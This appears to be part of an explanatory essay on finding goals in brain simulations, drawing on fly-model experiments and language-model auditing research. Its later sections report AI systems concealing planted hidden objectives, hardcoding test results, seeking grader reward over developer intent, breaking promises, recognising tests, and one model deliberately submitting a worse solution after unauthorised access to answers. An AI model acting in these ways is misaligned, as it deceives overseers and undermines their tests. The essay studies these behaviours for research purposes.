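Some cells also behaved differently across versions. In living flies, T4c neurons respond to upward movement. In the model, they responded most to upward movement in one group of versions, most to downward movement in another, and had no preferred direction in a third. The average task errors were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the versions with the direction reversed estimated movement almost as well as those with the correct direction.

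### Four ways to remove a connection

Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, used this model to test the tools that researchers use to explain trained networks. With only 604 type-to-type connections, it was possible to remove each one, measure the true effect, and check whether faster methods gave the same answer. The effect of connection $j$ is

$$e_j=\frac{M-M_{-j}}{M}$$

where $M$ is the movement the intact model reports and $M_{-j}$ is what it reports without the connection.

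The result depends on what replaces the current that the connection carried. Dhawan compared four options.

| Replacement | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing (zero ablation) | Whether the model needs the connection at all |
| Its average current on the same film | Intended to test changes over time, but leaks information about the film |
| Its average current on other films (held-out mean) | Whether the model needs what is specific to this film |
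| Its moment-by-moment current from another film | Whether information from that film changes the answer |

Dhawan looked for the smallest set of connections that could reproduce the full model's answer on at least six of eight films. When averages from the same film replaced all the other connections, the search found such sets in 16 of 20 cases, typically with only four or five connections. But in 13 of those 16, no path led from the light-sensing cells to the decoder, so the answer had leaked through the averages. With zero ablation, the same search found no adequate set of up to 60 connections in any of the ten versions tested.

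An evaluator could make the same mistake with a goal. Suppose they replace most of a fly's brain activity with its average from runs in which the fly walked to sugar on the left. The remaining neurons may seem sufficient for finding sugar because the averages already contain a signal to turn left.

### Estimating effects without removing anything

Removing 604 connections one at a time is manageable, but doing it for every connection in a whole brain would take far longer. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. It calculates how sensitive the output is to a small change in each neuron's input, then multiplies that sensitivity by the size of the change that an intervention would make:

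$$M-M_{-j}\approx\sum_t g_j(t)\,\bigl(c_j(t)-r_j(t)\bigr)$$

Here $c_j(t)$ is the current through the connection at time $t$, $r_j(t)$ is the current that would replace it, and $g_j(t)$ is the sensitivity of the output to current at that point. If several neurons receive the connection, their contributions add up.

For zero ablation, $r_j$ is 0. The two invented connections below show why this matters. Both have a sensitivity of 2.

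| Connection | Current on this film | Average on other films | Effect of zeroing | Effect of using the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.5 | 10 | 21 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Connection A provides steady support but carries little information about the film, whereas connection B is active only for this film. Setting a connection's activity to zero makes A look more important, while replacing it with its average makes B look more important.

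Dhawan found that mixing up these questions makes the estimates much less accurate. The tests covered two measures of movement in ten versions and compared the estimated order of the 604 effects with the true order, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agreement was 0.126 when Dhawan estimated the effects of zeroing but used held-out averages to measure the true effects. It rose to 0.872 when both used held-out averages.

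| Replacement assumed in the estimate | Replacement used for the true effect | Rank agreement | True top 20 found in estimated top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.89 | 10.0 |
| Zero | Held-out mean | 0.13 | 9.7 |
| Held-out mean | Held-out mean | 0.87 | 13.1 |
| Zero | Current from another film | 0.12 | 9.6 |
| Current from another film | Current from another film | 0.79 | 11.4 |

The last column shows that even with the wrong replacement, the method put almost half of the most important connections in its top 20. With the right replacement, it still missed about seven. Attribution patching therefore looks useful for choosing what to test, but not as a substitute for testing. It also needs a model whose output changes smoothly with its inputs. In the model of Shiu and colleagues, neurons either fire or don't, so a researcher would first have to replace the firing threshold with a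 smooth approximation.

The choice of replacement activity would matter especially for drives. A neuron that signals hunger might excite the feeding circuit steadily for hours, like connection A. Replacing its activity with its average from other runs of the same hungry fly would change almost nothing, so the neuron would seem irrelevant. Setting its activity to zero would reveal its effect, but this method would also pick out many neurons that merely keep the circuit active. Patching in activity from a fed copy of the fly would test the effect of hunger more directly.

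### Circuits that differ between versions

Dhawan also asked which cell types the model needs to detect movement. The eight subtypes of T4 and T5 neurons respond to movement in particular directions. A common measure of this selectivity compares a cell's response to its preferred direction with its response to the opposite one:

$$\text{DSI}=\frac{R_{\text{pref}}-R_{\text{null}}}{|R_{\text{pref}}|+|R_{\text{null}}|}$$

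A cell whose response is 8 in one direction and 2 in the opposite direction has a direction selectivity index (DSI) of 0.6. A reduced circuit passed if at least six of the eight subtypes kept at least half of their original DSI and a preferred direction within 45° of the original.

Based on textbook accounts of the fly's motion pathway, 32 cell types might be enough. Before the test, Dhawan predicted that they would pass in at least 7 of 10 versions, but they passed in 1 of those 10 and in 4 of all 50. A search that started from 21 basic types and added others one at a time found a passing circuit in 25 of the 50, usually after about seven additions. Mi1 was in all 25 circuits and TmY15 was in 23, but the other members varied. Versions with a passing circuit did about as well at the task as the rest.

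Silencing the outputs of all T4 and T5 neurons also had inconsistent effects. Afterward, 40 versions of the model gave their normal answer on at most two of eight films, but two versions still did so on six. Some of the loss may have occurred because the silencing also removed eight of the decoder's 34 input types. Even so, a researcher with only one version could have concluded, depending on which one it was, that these neurons are essential or that they are barely needed.

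The criterion was too easy to pass because an almost silent cell with responses of 0.08 and 0.02 has the same DSI as a cell with responses of 8 and 2. Dhawan took the passing circuits from six versions and also required the difference between the two responses to be between half and twice its original value. Only two of the six still passed.

A circuit also passed if it preserved tuning that was already wrong in the full version. Across the 50 full versions, only 190 of 400 preferred directions were within 45° of the direction known from real flies. Random directions would give about 100.

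The model's behavior doesn't show which version is right, or whether the wiring matters. Ordinary artificial networks trained on the same task were susceptible to some of the same motion illusions. Living flies turn when they see a certain stationary pattern of light and dark gradients. Only 3 of the model's 50 versions responded correctly to this pattern, and only 3 others responded correctly to its mirror image. No version responded correctly to both, and neither did any of the ordinary networks.

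### Why the same data can fit different circuits

Non-identifiability means that several explanations fit all the available data equally well. It affects circuits as well as rewards inferred from choices. Suppose a sugar neuron excites a middle neuron, which excites a motor neuron. The middle neuron fires $a$ times as fast as the sugar neuron, and the motor neuron fires $b$ times as fast as the middle one. If 10 Hz in the sugar neuron produces 30 Hz in the motor neuron, then $ab=3$, which many pairs of values satisfy.

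| Model | $a$ | $b$ | Middle neuron | Motor neuron | Motor neuron if an experimenter sets the middle one to 10 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong first step | 3 | 1 | 30 Hz | 30 Hz | 10 Hz |
| Strong second step | 0.5 | 6 | 5 Hz | 30 Hz | 60 Hz |

Recording the middle neuron once, or stimulating it, would distinguish the two models, but more recordings of the sugar and motor neurons would not.

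Living animals vary in this way too. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder modeled a small circuit that produces a stomach rhythm in crabs and lobsters, and found that very different settings of the neurons and synapses gave similar activity. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a more recent set of model circuits for the same rhythm. The neurons in all of them fired in the same order with similar timing, yet 7 of the 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of their allowed range.

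Marder (2018) reports in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* that many of the important parameters in real crustaceans differ two- to sixfold between individual animals. The animals cope well with large changes in temperature or acidity, but extreme changes make the rhythm break down in ways that reveal these hidden differences. An evaluator could likewise test versions of a simulated animal under extreme conditions to look for differences between them.

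Cortical models have the same problem. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* describes ten models trained to match recorded activity without the usual biological limits on synaptic strength. They matched it about as well as models with those limits, scoring 0.70 against 0.73 on peak firing rates. However, the rules linking neurons' preferences to connection strength had changed. In one layer, excitatory connections were now stronger between neurons with dissimilar preferences, rather than similar ones.

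A connectome narrows the possibilities for how each neuron behaves, especially when each neuron connects to few others. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this with artificial networks that recognised handwritten digits. They gave one network's wiring to a second network, trained it on the same task, and compared the activity of matching neurons. The typical correlation was 0.85 when 10% of possible connections existed, but 0.38 when 80% did. Adding a noisy estimate of each connection's strength raised the typical correlation above 0.9 in every case.

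Recordings can supply much of the information that the wiring doesn't. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025), Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar present a theory based on two networks with the same connectome, a "teacher" that stands for the real brain and a "student" that stands for the model. The student can perform the teacher's task and still have different internal activity. Training it to match recordings from a few of the teacher's neurons can remove this ambiguity, provided that researchers choose those neurons well. With recordings from too few neurons, a circuit that passes activity along a chain can look like one that holds a stable memory.

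In the fly vision model, a well-chosen measurement of one neuron type can also correct others. Versions that got T4c's preferred direction of motion wrong also swapped the preferences for light and dark in two of its input neurons, Mi4 and Mi9. Researchers who measured T4c in a real fly and discarded the versions that disagreed would therefore correct Mi4 and Mi9 without recording from them.

Researchers may be able to recover a circuit from its activity if they record enough of it. *Graph Neural Networks Recover Interpretable Circuit Models from Neural Activity* reports a method that learned the connections and dynamics of a smaller version of the fly vision model, with 13,741 neurons, from its simulated activity. The method also correctly predicted the effects of removing connections. Nobody has recordings that complete from a living fly, so for now this result mainly applies to simulations,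 where the evaluator can already read the connections.

Good task performance is not a reliable substitute for recordings. Lappalainen and colleagues found that versions with lower task error tended to have more realistic tuning, and suggested ranking versions by task error. In *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling*, Karaneen, Schomburg and Chklovskii (2026) repeated the training under nominally identical conditions. The versions again performed similarly, but the group with the lowest error did not reliably match the responses of real flies, and small differences in error changed which group ranked first. Similarly, among several versions of a simulated animal, the one that forages best may not have the motives most like the original's.

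### A goal that holds in every fitting model

Nobody tested the microprocessor or the fly vision model for goals. The chip only started its games, and the vision model only estimates movement, so it has no goal. Applying their lessons to goals is therefore an extrapolation, but the problems are probably worse when looking for goals, because an evaluator usually knows less about what to look for.

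Suppose someone claims that a simulated fly stores a goal direction in its FC2 neurons, as real flies do while they hold a course. The evaluator should train many versions that differ in every property the data don't determine, discard those that contradict recordings from living flies, and test the claim in each remaining version. In each one, the FC2 signal should pass the same jump and stimulation tests that it passed in living flies. If the claim holds in only half of the versions, as happened with Dhawan's circuit criterion, it describes those versions rather than the fly.

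If 50 versions all pass, and they are a random sample of the models that fit, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 6% of such models would fail. But they probably aren't a random sample, because training finds some solutions more easily than others. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* describes an alternative that estimates the whole range of settings that fit a recording. Researchers used it on a model of the crab circuit with 31 parameters, but it is unclear whether it could handle a whole-brain model.

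The versions should also come from more than one reconstruction of the brain. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) found that differences between reconstructions can be about as large as differences between flies, and that these reconstruction differences break trained models of the compass. A goal that disappeared when the simulation was rebuilt from a new release of the same connectome would be poor evidence about the fly.

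Comparisons with altered wiring need similar care. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) found that earlier reports of an advantage for real wiring could come from unequal starting values and unsuitable random networks. The advantage largely disappeared when every network started from scratch and the random ones kept each neuron's number of connections. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) retrained one version of the fly vision model for up to 100,000 steps with real, mirrored and shuffled wiring, and found that the ranking depended on the training step chosen for the comparison. An evaluator testing whether a goal comes from the wiring should therefore choose that step in advance.

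Differences between the versions' predictions can also guide the next experiment. Suppose half of the versions predict that a fly with silenced FC2 neurons will still return to its course after a jump, and half predict that it won't. Both halves fit the existing data, so more data of the same kind wouldn't help choose between them. Silencing those neurons in living flies would eliminate one half, and the evaluator could then look for another experiment for which the remaining versions predict different results.

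## Finding goals in trained networks and transferring the tools

To measure how well a method finds goals, researchers need a system whose goal they know. They can train a goal into a network and then check whether people who don't know the goal can find it.

### Hidden goals in language models

A language model is a network trained to predict text. Developers usually train it further, often with scores from another network called a reward model. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model the hidden goal of getting high scores from reward models. They trained it on synthetic documents about which responses reward models score highly, then trained it to conceal the goal. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the goal. The team that failed could only converse with the model,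 whereas the others could also examine its internals and its training data.

A team of people can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the investigator and 56 models as targets. Each target has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. To plant a behaviour, the researchers trained the target on either conversations that show it or documents that describe it. They then trained the target to imitate answers that don't reveal the behaviour, and in some cases also penalised it for confessing.

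The investigator could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it guessed up to ten times, and the attempt counted as a success if any guess was correct. The researchers ran this test 16 times for each combination of target and tool.

| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
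| Text completion, with a helper model | The target continues many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | The target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | The investigator chooses the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Petri | Another auditing agent supplies conversations it has had with the target | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The investigator pushes the target's activity in an "honest" direction | 22.3% |

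The three best tools use only the target's text, and their success depended on the helper model writing many varied inputs. Without it, the same tools did no better than chatting, partly because the investigator often didn't use them.

Tools that examine or alter the target's internal activity helped less. These tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and imitation alone. When training had also penalized confessions, the investigator did about 4 percentage points worse with the tools than without them. Honesty steering made results worse overall, and the steered targets often admitted to misbehavior they didn't have.

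Looking inside did help with some behaviors. Certain targets were skeptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with one of them. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into features that researchers can label, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity. But it succeeded in 15 runs using text completion with a helper.

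The investigator sometimes failed even with good evidence. One target cheated at programming by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder revealed features related to programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Someone studying a simulated fly could similarly record the right neurons but never think of the experiment that would explain them.

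A newer tool describes a network's activity in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together. One turns a list of activity values $h$ into a description $z$, and the other tries to reconstruct the values from the description alone. Training reduces the average error

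$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert^2$$

where $\hat h(z)$ is the reconstruction. The reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80% of the variance in activity. Auditing agents with this tool were better at finding the root cause of the misbehavior in the model of Marks and colleagues than agents with other tools, and could succeed without its training data. However, the descriptions contain false details. If a text mentions a dynasty, for instance, the description may name a king who isn't in the text. More training doesn't always help either. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that performance on all their tests improved early in training, but that extended training could make it worse on some auditing tests.

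### Planted behavior may be easier to find

A brain simulation would get its goals from an animal, not an experimenter, so tools that find planted goals may not work on it. How easily a tool finds a planted behavior depends heavily on how researchers planted it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in small language models, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The quirks were often harder to find when they were mixed into a normal stage of the model's training than when they were added afterwards. They were generally much harder to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers.

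*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that measures of how realistic a planted behavior is correlate with how easily auditors find it. It recommends judging models with planted behaviors by several measures, not just by how strongly they show the behavior. But the evidence is correlational, and a model trained to score well on the measures might still be unrealistic.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) got more discouraging results in *Would this change your answer?*, where they looked for odd behavior that nobody had planted and edited the prompts to find its causes. For example, they asked the model Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing a function that returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. It gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of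 30 answers. The original names had evidently misled it.

The researchers then had an AI agent predict which edits would change a behavior. The agent could read the original conversation, and in some conditions it could also use a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder. None of the three tools improved its predictions. The tools usually revealed both the feature that the edit would change and the behavior, but rarely showed how the two were related. Among edits that changed the behavior, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly described the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

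This result is a reason for caution about reading goals from activity alone. It is weaker evidence about experiments that change the activity, because Karvonen's team did not let the agent intervene. An evaluator with a brain simulation could intervene.

### Game-playing agents that learned a stand-in

Networks can also learn an unintended goal without anyone planting it. In *Goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the right and often missed it. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a stand-in for the intended goal. A simulated fly whose walking controllers had learned in arenas with sugar on the brighter side might similarly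 walk toward light rather than sugar.

Moving the coin shows which stand-in goal a network learned, but not how the network represents it. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked inside a network that had learned to reach cheese near the top right of a maze. In new mazes, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner. They found eleven channels, each a map-like sheet of units, that tracked the cheese's position. By editing these channels, they could often redirect the network. Their control was only partial because the network stored several copies of the target, and an edit could leave some of them intact.

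An agent may also represent the steps it will take. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares and can easily get a box stuck. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, from a Sokoban agent's activity, which way it would later move across each square and push the boxes. The researchers could change the agent's route by changing the predicted plan inside the network. This agent is more like a brain simulation than most language models are, because its recurrent connections feed activity back into the network over time.

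Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar to a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, as it wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and their tool indicated that the model was already planning to end the second with "rabbit". They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and edited related words in the description. They then turned both descriptions back into activity, took the difference $\Delta$ and added it to the model's own activity $h$:

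$$h\;\rightarrow\;h+\alpha\lVert h\rVert\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The edit worked about half the time, usually making the line end in "mouse" or "house". The experiment has the same logic as moving the goal signal in a fly's FC2 neurons, except that nobody had to know beforehand which units held the plan.

### Pleasing the grader or the user

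Language models can also learn a stand-in for the intended goal. During training, an automated grader often scores a model's answers, and the model may learn to satisfy the grader instead of the user or developer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model behaves just like one that follows the developer's intentions as long as the grader rewards what the developer intends. The researchers therefore had to make the grader's rewards conflict with the developer's intentions to tell the two kinds of model apart.

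They did so by training models further on synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, about what the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership prefer. The documents never described an AI system acting on those preferences, so a model could not copy that behavior from them. Most of the preferences concerned trivial points of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks.

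Changing one belief at a time didn't work. For example, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which European law favoured a certain style. The model inferred that the leadership must agree with the law and adopted the style. So the researchers gave each model two opposing beliefs. One copy learned that the grader prefers double quotation marks and the leadership prefers single ones, and another copy learned the reverse. They measured the gap

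$$\text{gap}=\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

$p_1$ is the share of the first copy's answers that use double quotation marks, and $p_2$ is the same share for the second copy. Each logarithm is the log-odds of using them. A positive gap means the model follows the grader more than the leadership, which stands for the developer. Any bias toward double quotation marks that both copies share tends to cancel out.

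To check the method, the researchers applied it to three models, which they had trained to please the grader, the users and the leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it was right about the grader and leadership models, but the user-pleasing model seemed to favour the grader slightly. The researchers attribute this to that model's training, since the original model already leaned toward the grader.

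They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of a training run that included no safety training. Over the run, the models increasingly sided with the grader, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The researchers also used a task in which a model has to promise not to use a certain tool but needs it to finish. The table shows how often an early and a late version broke the promise. The gaps in the last column are calculated from the percentages.

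| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A late version kept its promise, but its honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. The method also detected a difference between models that another organisation had trained to cheat on programming tests and the original models. In one of the trained models, the average shift toward the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original. In another, it was 15, compared with 2.

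These results are good evidence that training can increase reward-seeking, though the o3 result comes from a single run. A result with no gap is harder to interpret, because the model may not seek reward, or it may have failed to absorb the documents or recall them during the task. The further training may also have changed something besides the belief.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It makes tests weaker evidence about a model's goals, because a model with a bad goal can behave well during tests and pursue that goal at other times. Suppose a model with a bad goal recognises 90% of tests, behaves well in those and misbehaves in the rest, while a model with a good goal always passes. Passing one test then multiplies the odds that a model's goal is good by only 1/0.9, or about 1.1.

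If recognition were independent from one test to the next, the bad model would pass 20 tests in a row only about 12% of the time. But tests from the same laboratory often look alike, and a model that recognises one may recognise them all, in which case running more would add little evidence.

Models sometimes reason about tests. Højmark and colleagues show an example in which a model decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward that. This is one reason they changed the models' beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt. They also cite Anthropic's report that its model Claude Mythos Preview, after gaining unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

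A model's text doesn't always reveal such reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite another Anthropic report, on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their tool indicated evaluation awareness more often in tests than in real use, and less often after they made the tests more realistic. That pattern supports the view that the tool detects evaluation awareness, though nobody can check directly what the model believed.

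A simulated fly may behave unusually in a test arena because the arena differs from everything it has encountered before, even though the fly is unlikely to know that it is in an experiment. The test is then poor evidence of its ordinary behavior. To reduce this problem, an experimenter could save the fly's state during an ordinary run and change only one thing, such as the position of the sugar. Evaluation awareness in the full sense would matter mainly for a simulated person, who might recognize a laboratory task and work out what the researchers hoped to see.

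### Features or single neurons

Before researchers can locate a goal inside a network, they must decide which parts to examine. For years, individual neurons seemed a poor choice because many appeared to have several unrelated functions. For example, one neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping groups of neurons.

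Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate the concepts again. They approximate a network's activity $h$ as

$$h\approx\sum_k f_k\,\mathbf d_k$$

where each $\mathbf d_k$ is a fixed pattern of activity and $f_k$ is how strongly that pattern is present. Training keeps most of the $f_k$ at zero at any moment. Researchers then label a pattern by reading the texts in which it is strong. However, Hu and colleagues point out that these features are not a unique way to divide up the activity. When researchers train several autoencoders separately, individual features may differ between them, even though the larger patterns they form together are reproducible. A "sugar-seeking feature" that appeared in only one autoencoder would therefore be weak evidence of a goal.

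Several researchers made a new case in 2026 for analyzing networks by their single neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a language model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Cammarata splits each neuron into two halves, its positive and its negative activity, and estimates that about 90% of these halves in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. The figures depend on what counts as one job and how much weight weak activity gets.

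In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron does as well as when it is active. A neuron in these models adds its activity times a fixed list of numbers to a running total that later layers read. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate a neuron might think it had two functions when it adds the same thing in both contexts. One neuron, for example, adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

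This approach could help with the fly's MP1 neurons, which are active both when the fly is full and when it learns from punishment. A researcher could measure what MP1 activity does to other neurons in each situation instead of choosing one label. The effects might vary more than in a language model, since what a real neuron does to others depends on receptors and on the chemicals around it.

Even in the new results, explaining a model takes many neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons available for each token in the relevant parts of one model, and its prediction error rose by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in error in 23 models. The share of neurons that a model had to keep fell as models got larger, from 37.9% to 21.5% in one family, but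 the largest model in that family still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

There is also some evidence that single neurons help in audits. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared each neuron in a model with its counterpart from before the model learned a hidden behavior, and the comparison helped an auditor find the behavior. No one has a version of a fly's brain from before it had goals, so the closest equivalents would be copies of the same simulated fly before and after it learns something, or when it is hungry and when it is full.

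### How a brain simulation differs

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) notes that a trained network's design, data, task and learning rule are all explicit and measurable. A brain simulation lacks some of this information but has other advantages.

| Property | Trained language model | Brain simulation from a connectome |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Known, though the model may have learned something else | None for the wiring, but known for any parts the modeller trained |
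| Text for labelling activity | Always available | None in an animal, so researchers have to use stimuli and movements |
| Gradients, which show how small changes affect the output | Usable | Usable with smooth neurons, approximate with spiking ones |
| Dynamics | Usually a fixed series of layers for each token | Spikes and loops that continue over time |
| Named cell types | None | Many, some with known roles |
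| Living animal for comparison | None | The species, though rarely the same individual |
| New beliefs | Training on documents | Training with cues and outcomes, if the simulation can learn |
| Copies | As many as needed | As many as needed, but from only a few mapped brains |

The next table rates the tools by whether they would transfer to a simulated animal. FlyHack tested the ablation, patching and gradient methods on the fly's visual system. The other ratings are inferences from how the tools work.

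| Tool | Does it transfer? | Reason or necessary change |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the training data | Nothing to work on in the wiring | It could still reveal a goal in trained controllers |
| Text completion, user sampling and prefilling | Nothing to work on | Animals don't produce text |
| Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders | Nothing to work on in their present form | They rely on language models that can interpret the target's activity |
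| Sparse autoencoders | With changes | Use activity over short periods and label features by stimuli and movements |
| Examining single neurons | Yes | Cell types provide a starting point |
| Probes, ablation and patching | Yes | The goal still has to differ from other variables, such as heading |
| Gradient estimates | With changes | Smooth the firing threshold and follow effects through time |
| Tests with opposing beliefs | With changes | Replace documents with learned cues |
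| Planted-goal audits | With changes | Plant the goal in connections or through learning |

Following gradients through time could be difficult even with smooth neurons. A five-second memory simulated in steps of 1 ms covers 5,000 steps. If each step multiplies the sensitivity of the output by 0.999, an early change will seem to have less than 1% of its original effect, while a factor of 1.001 will make the effect seem almost 150 times larger. An estimate that works for a brief flash of light could therefore fail for a goal that the fly holds for minutes, so the experimenter should check it by changing some of the neurons.

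Sparse autoencoders would face a different problem. A language model's activity comes from text on almost every subject, whereas a simulated fly's may all come from time spent near one patch of sugar. If the fly always turns left to approach the sugar, the features for turning left and seeking sugar would be active together. The autoencoder might merge them into one feature, which the researcher could easily mislabel. Varying the arena before collecting the activity would help.

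### Opposing beliefs and planted goals in a fly

Højmark and colleagues' method could work without documents if the simulated fly can learn from reward. Suppose we want to know whether the fly seeks sweetness or energy, which usually come together in sugar. We could save the fly's state and train two copies. The first learns that odour A comes with a sweet taste but no energy, while odour B comes with energy but no sweet taste. The second learns the reverse. We then let both copies choose between the odours without any food.

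If the first copy chooses A 80% of the time and the second does so 30% of the time, the gap is

$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2}-\ln\frac{0.3}{0.7}\approx2.2$$

A positive gap means sweetness influences the choice more than energy does. If the softmax rule holds, an inborn liking for odour A raises both log-odds by the same amount and cancels out of the gap. We should also test each cue separately, since a fly that had learned only about sweetness would give the same result as one that had learned about both and preferred sweetness. Current whole-brain models would need to learn better from reward, and to have a body in which energy matters, before we could use this test on them.

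Planted goals could be useful sooner, because they would show whether an evaluator's methods work on brain simulations. One group could prepare 20 copies of a simulated fly and toss a coin for each. For heads, they adjust some connections so that the fly seeks an odour it would otherwise ignore. For tails, they make random changes of about the same size that don't produce a new goal. Other teams then try to identify which flies have a planted goal and what it is. Some teams see only behavior, some can also record neurons, and some can inspect and change the wiring.

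A team that guessed at random would classify 15 or more flies correctly about 2% of the time, so a score of 15 would be fairly good evidence that a team's method works. The test needs flies without a planted goal because some methods, like honesty steering, find goals that aren't there. The researchers should also plant the goal in several ways and make sure the flies show it about equally strongly. Otherwise, the teams might detect only the traces of one planting method.

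A further test could use a goal that nobody planted, the direction that FC2 neurons carry in living flies. If a simulated fly could form and use that signal itself, the organisers could remove the names of its neurons, scramble their order and hide their positions. If a team then identified the FC2 neurons from activity and experiments alone, it would have found a natural goal signal, and recordings from living flies would confirm the answer.

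## Asking a simulated person

Nobody has simulated a person, so the only evidence about how well a simulated person could explain their goals comes from proposals and from experiments on living people. The closest model to a human simulation is the basic human-scale one described earlier. Researchers at Fudan University gave it 86 billion neurons in 2024 and needed about ten hours to simulate five minutes of activity. Schons explains in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the researchers extrapolated its wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The scan was of one researcher's brain, but it couldn't show which synapses held that person's memories or preferences.

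Stanford's planned digital twin won't simulate a particular person either. According to The Transmitter, the team wants to train it on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. If the model answered questions about its goals, it would probably be predicting what people tend to answer, much like the language model trained on a diary. Only an emulation of one individual could report that person's motives by introspection.

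### Whether a copy keeps the original's values

The case for trusting an emulated person is that whatever makes people want things is in their brains, so an accurate copy of a brain should want the same things. *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* is a LessWrong discussion of the researcher davidad's plan to scan a human brain. Its organiser, jacobjacob, suggests that an uploaded human might come with a better guarantee of good values than a language model. One participant adds that we roughly know how human minds work and go wrong, so even an upload's failures would be familiar. This participant worries about "humanish" systems, which act like people but work differently, yet expects experimenters to be able to check whether an upload's responses have the normal causes.

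Roger Dearnaley accepts that a good copy of a person would have human desires, but in *3. Uploading* he argues that this is very different from caring about what other people want. Stalin had human desires, and an accurate copy of him would be a tyrant. Most people are far better than Stalin, but they still need laws and locks. Dearnaley also expects power to corrupt uploads that start out decent, because they could think faster than other people, copy themselves and perhaps raise their own intelligence. He considers uploading more dangerous than AI unless people first build a well-aligned AI that can enforce the law on uploads.

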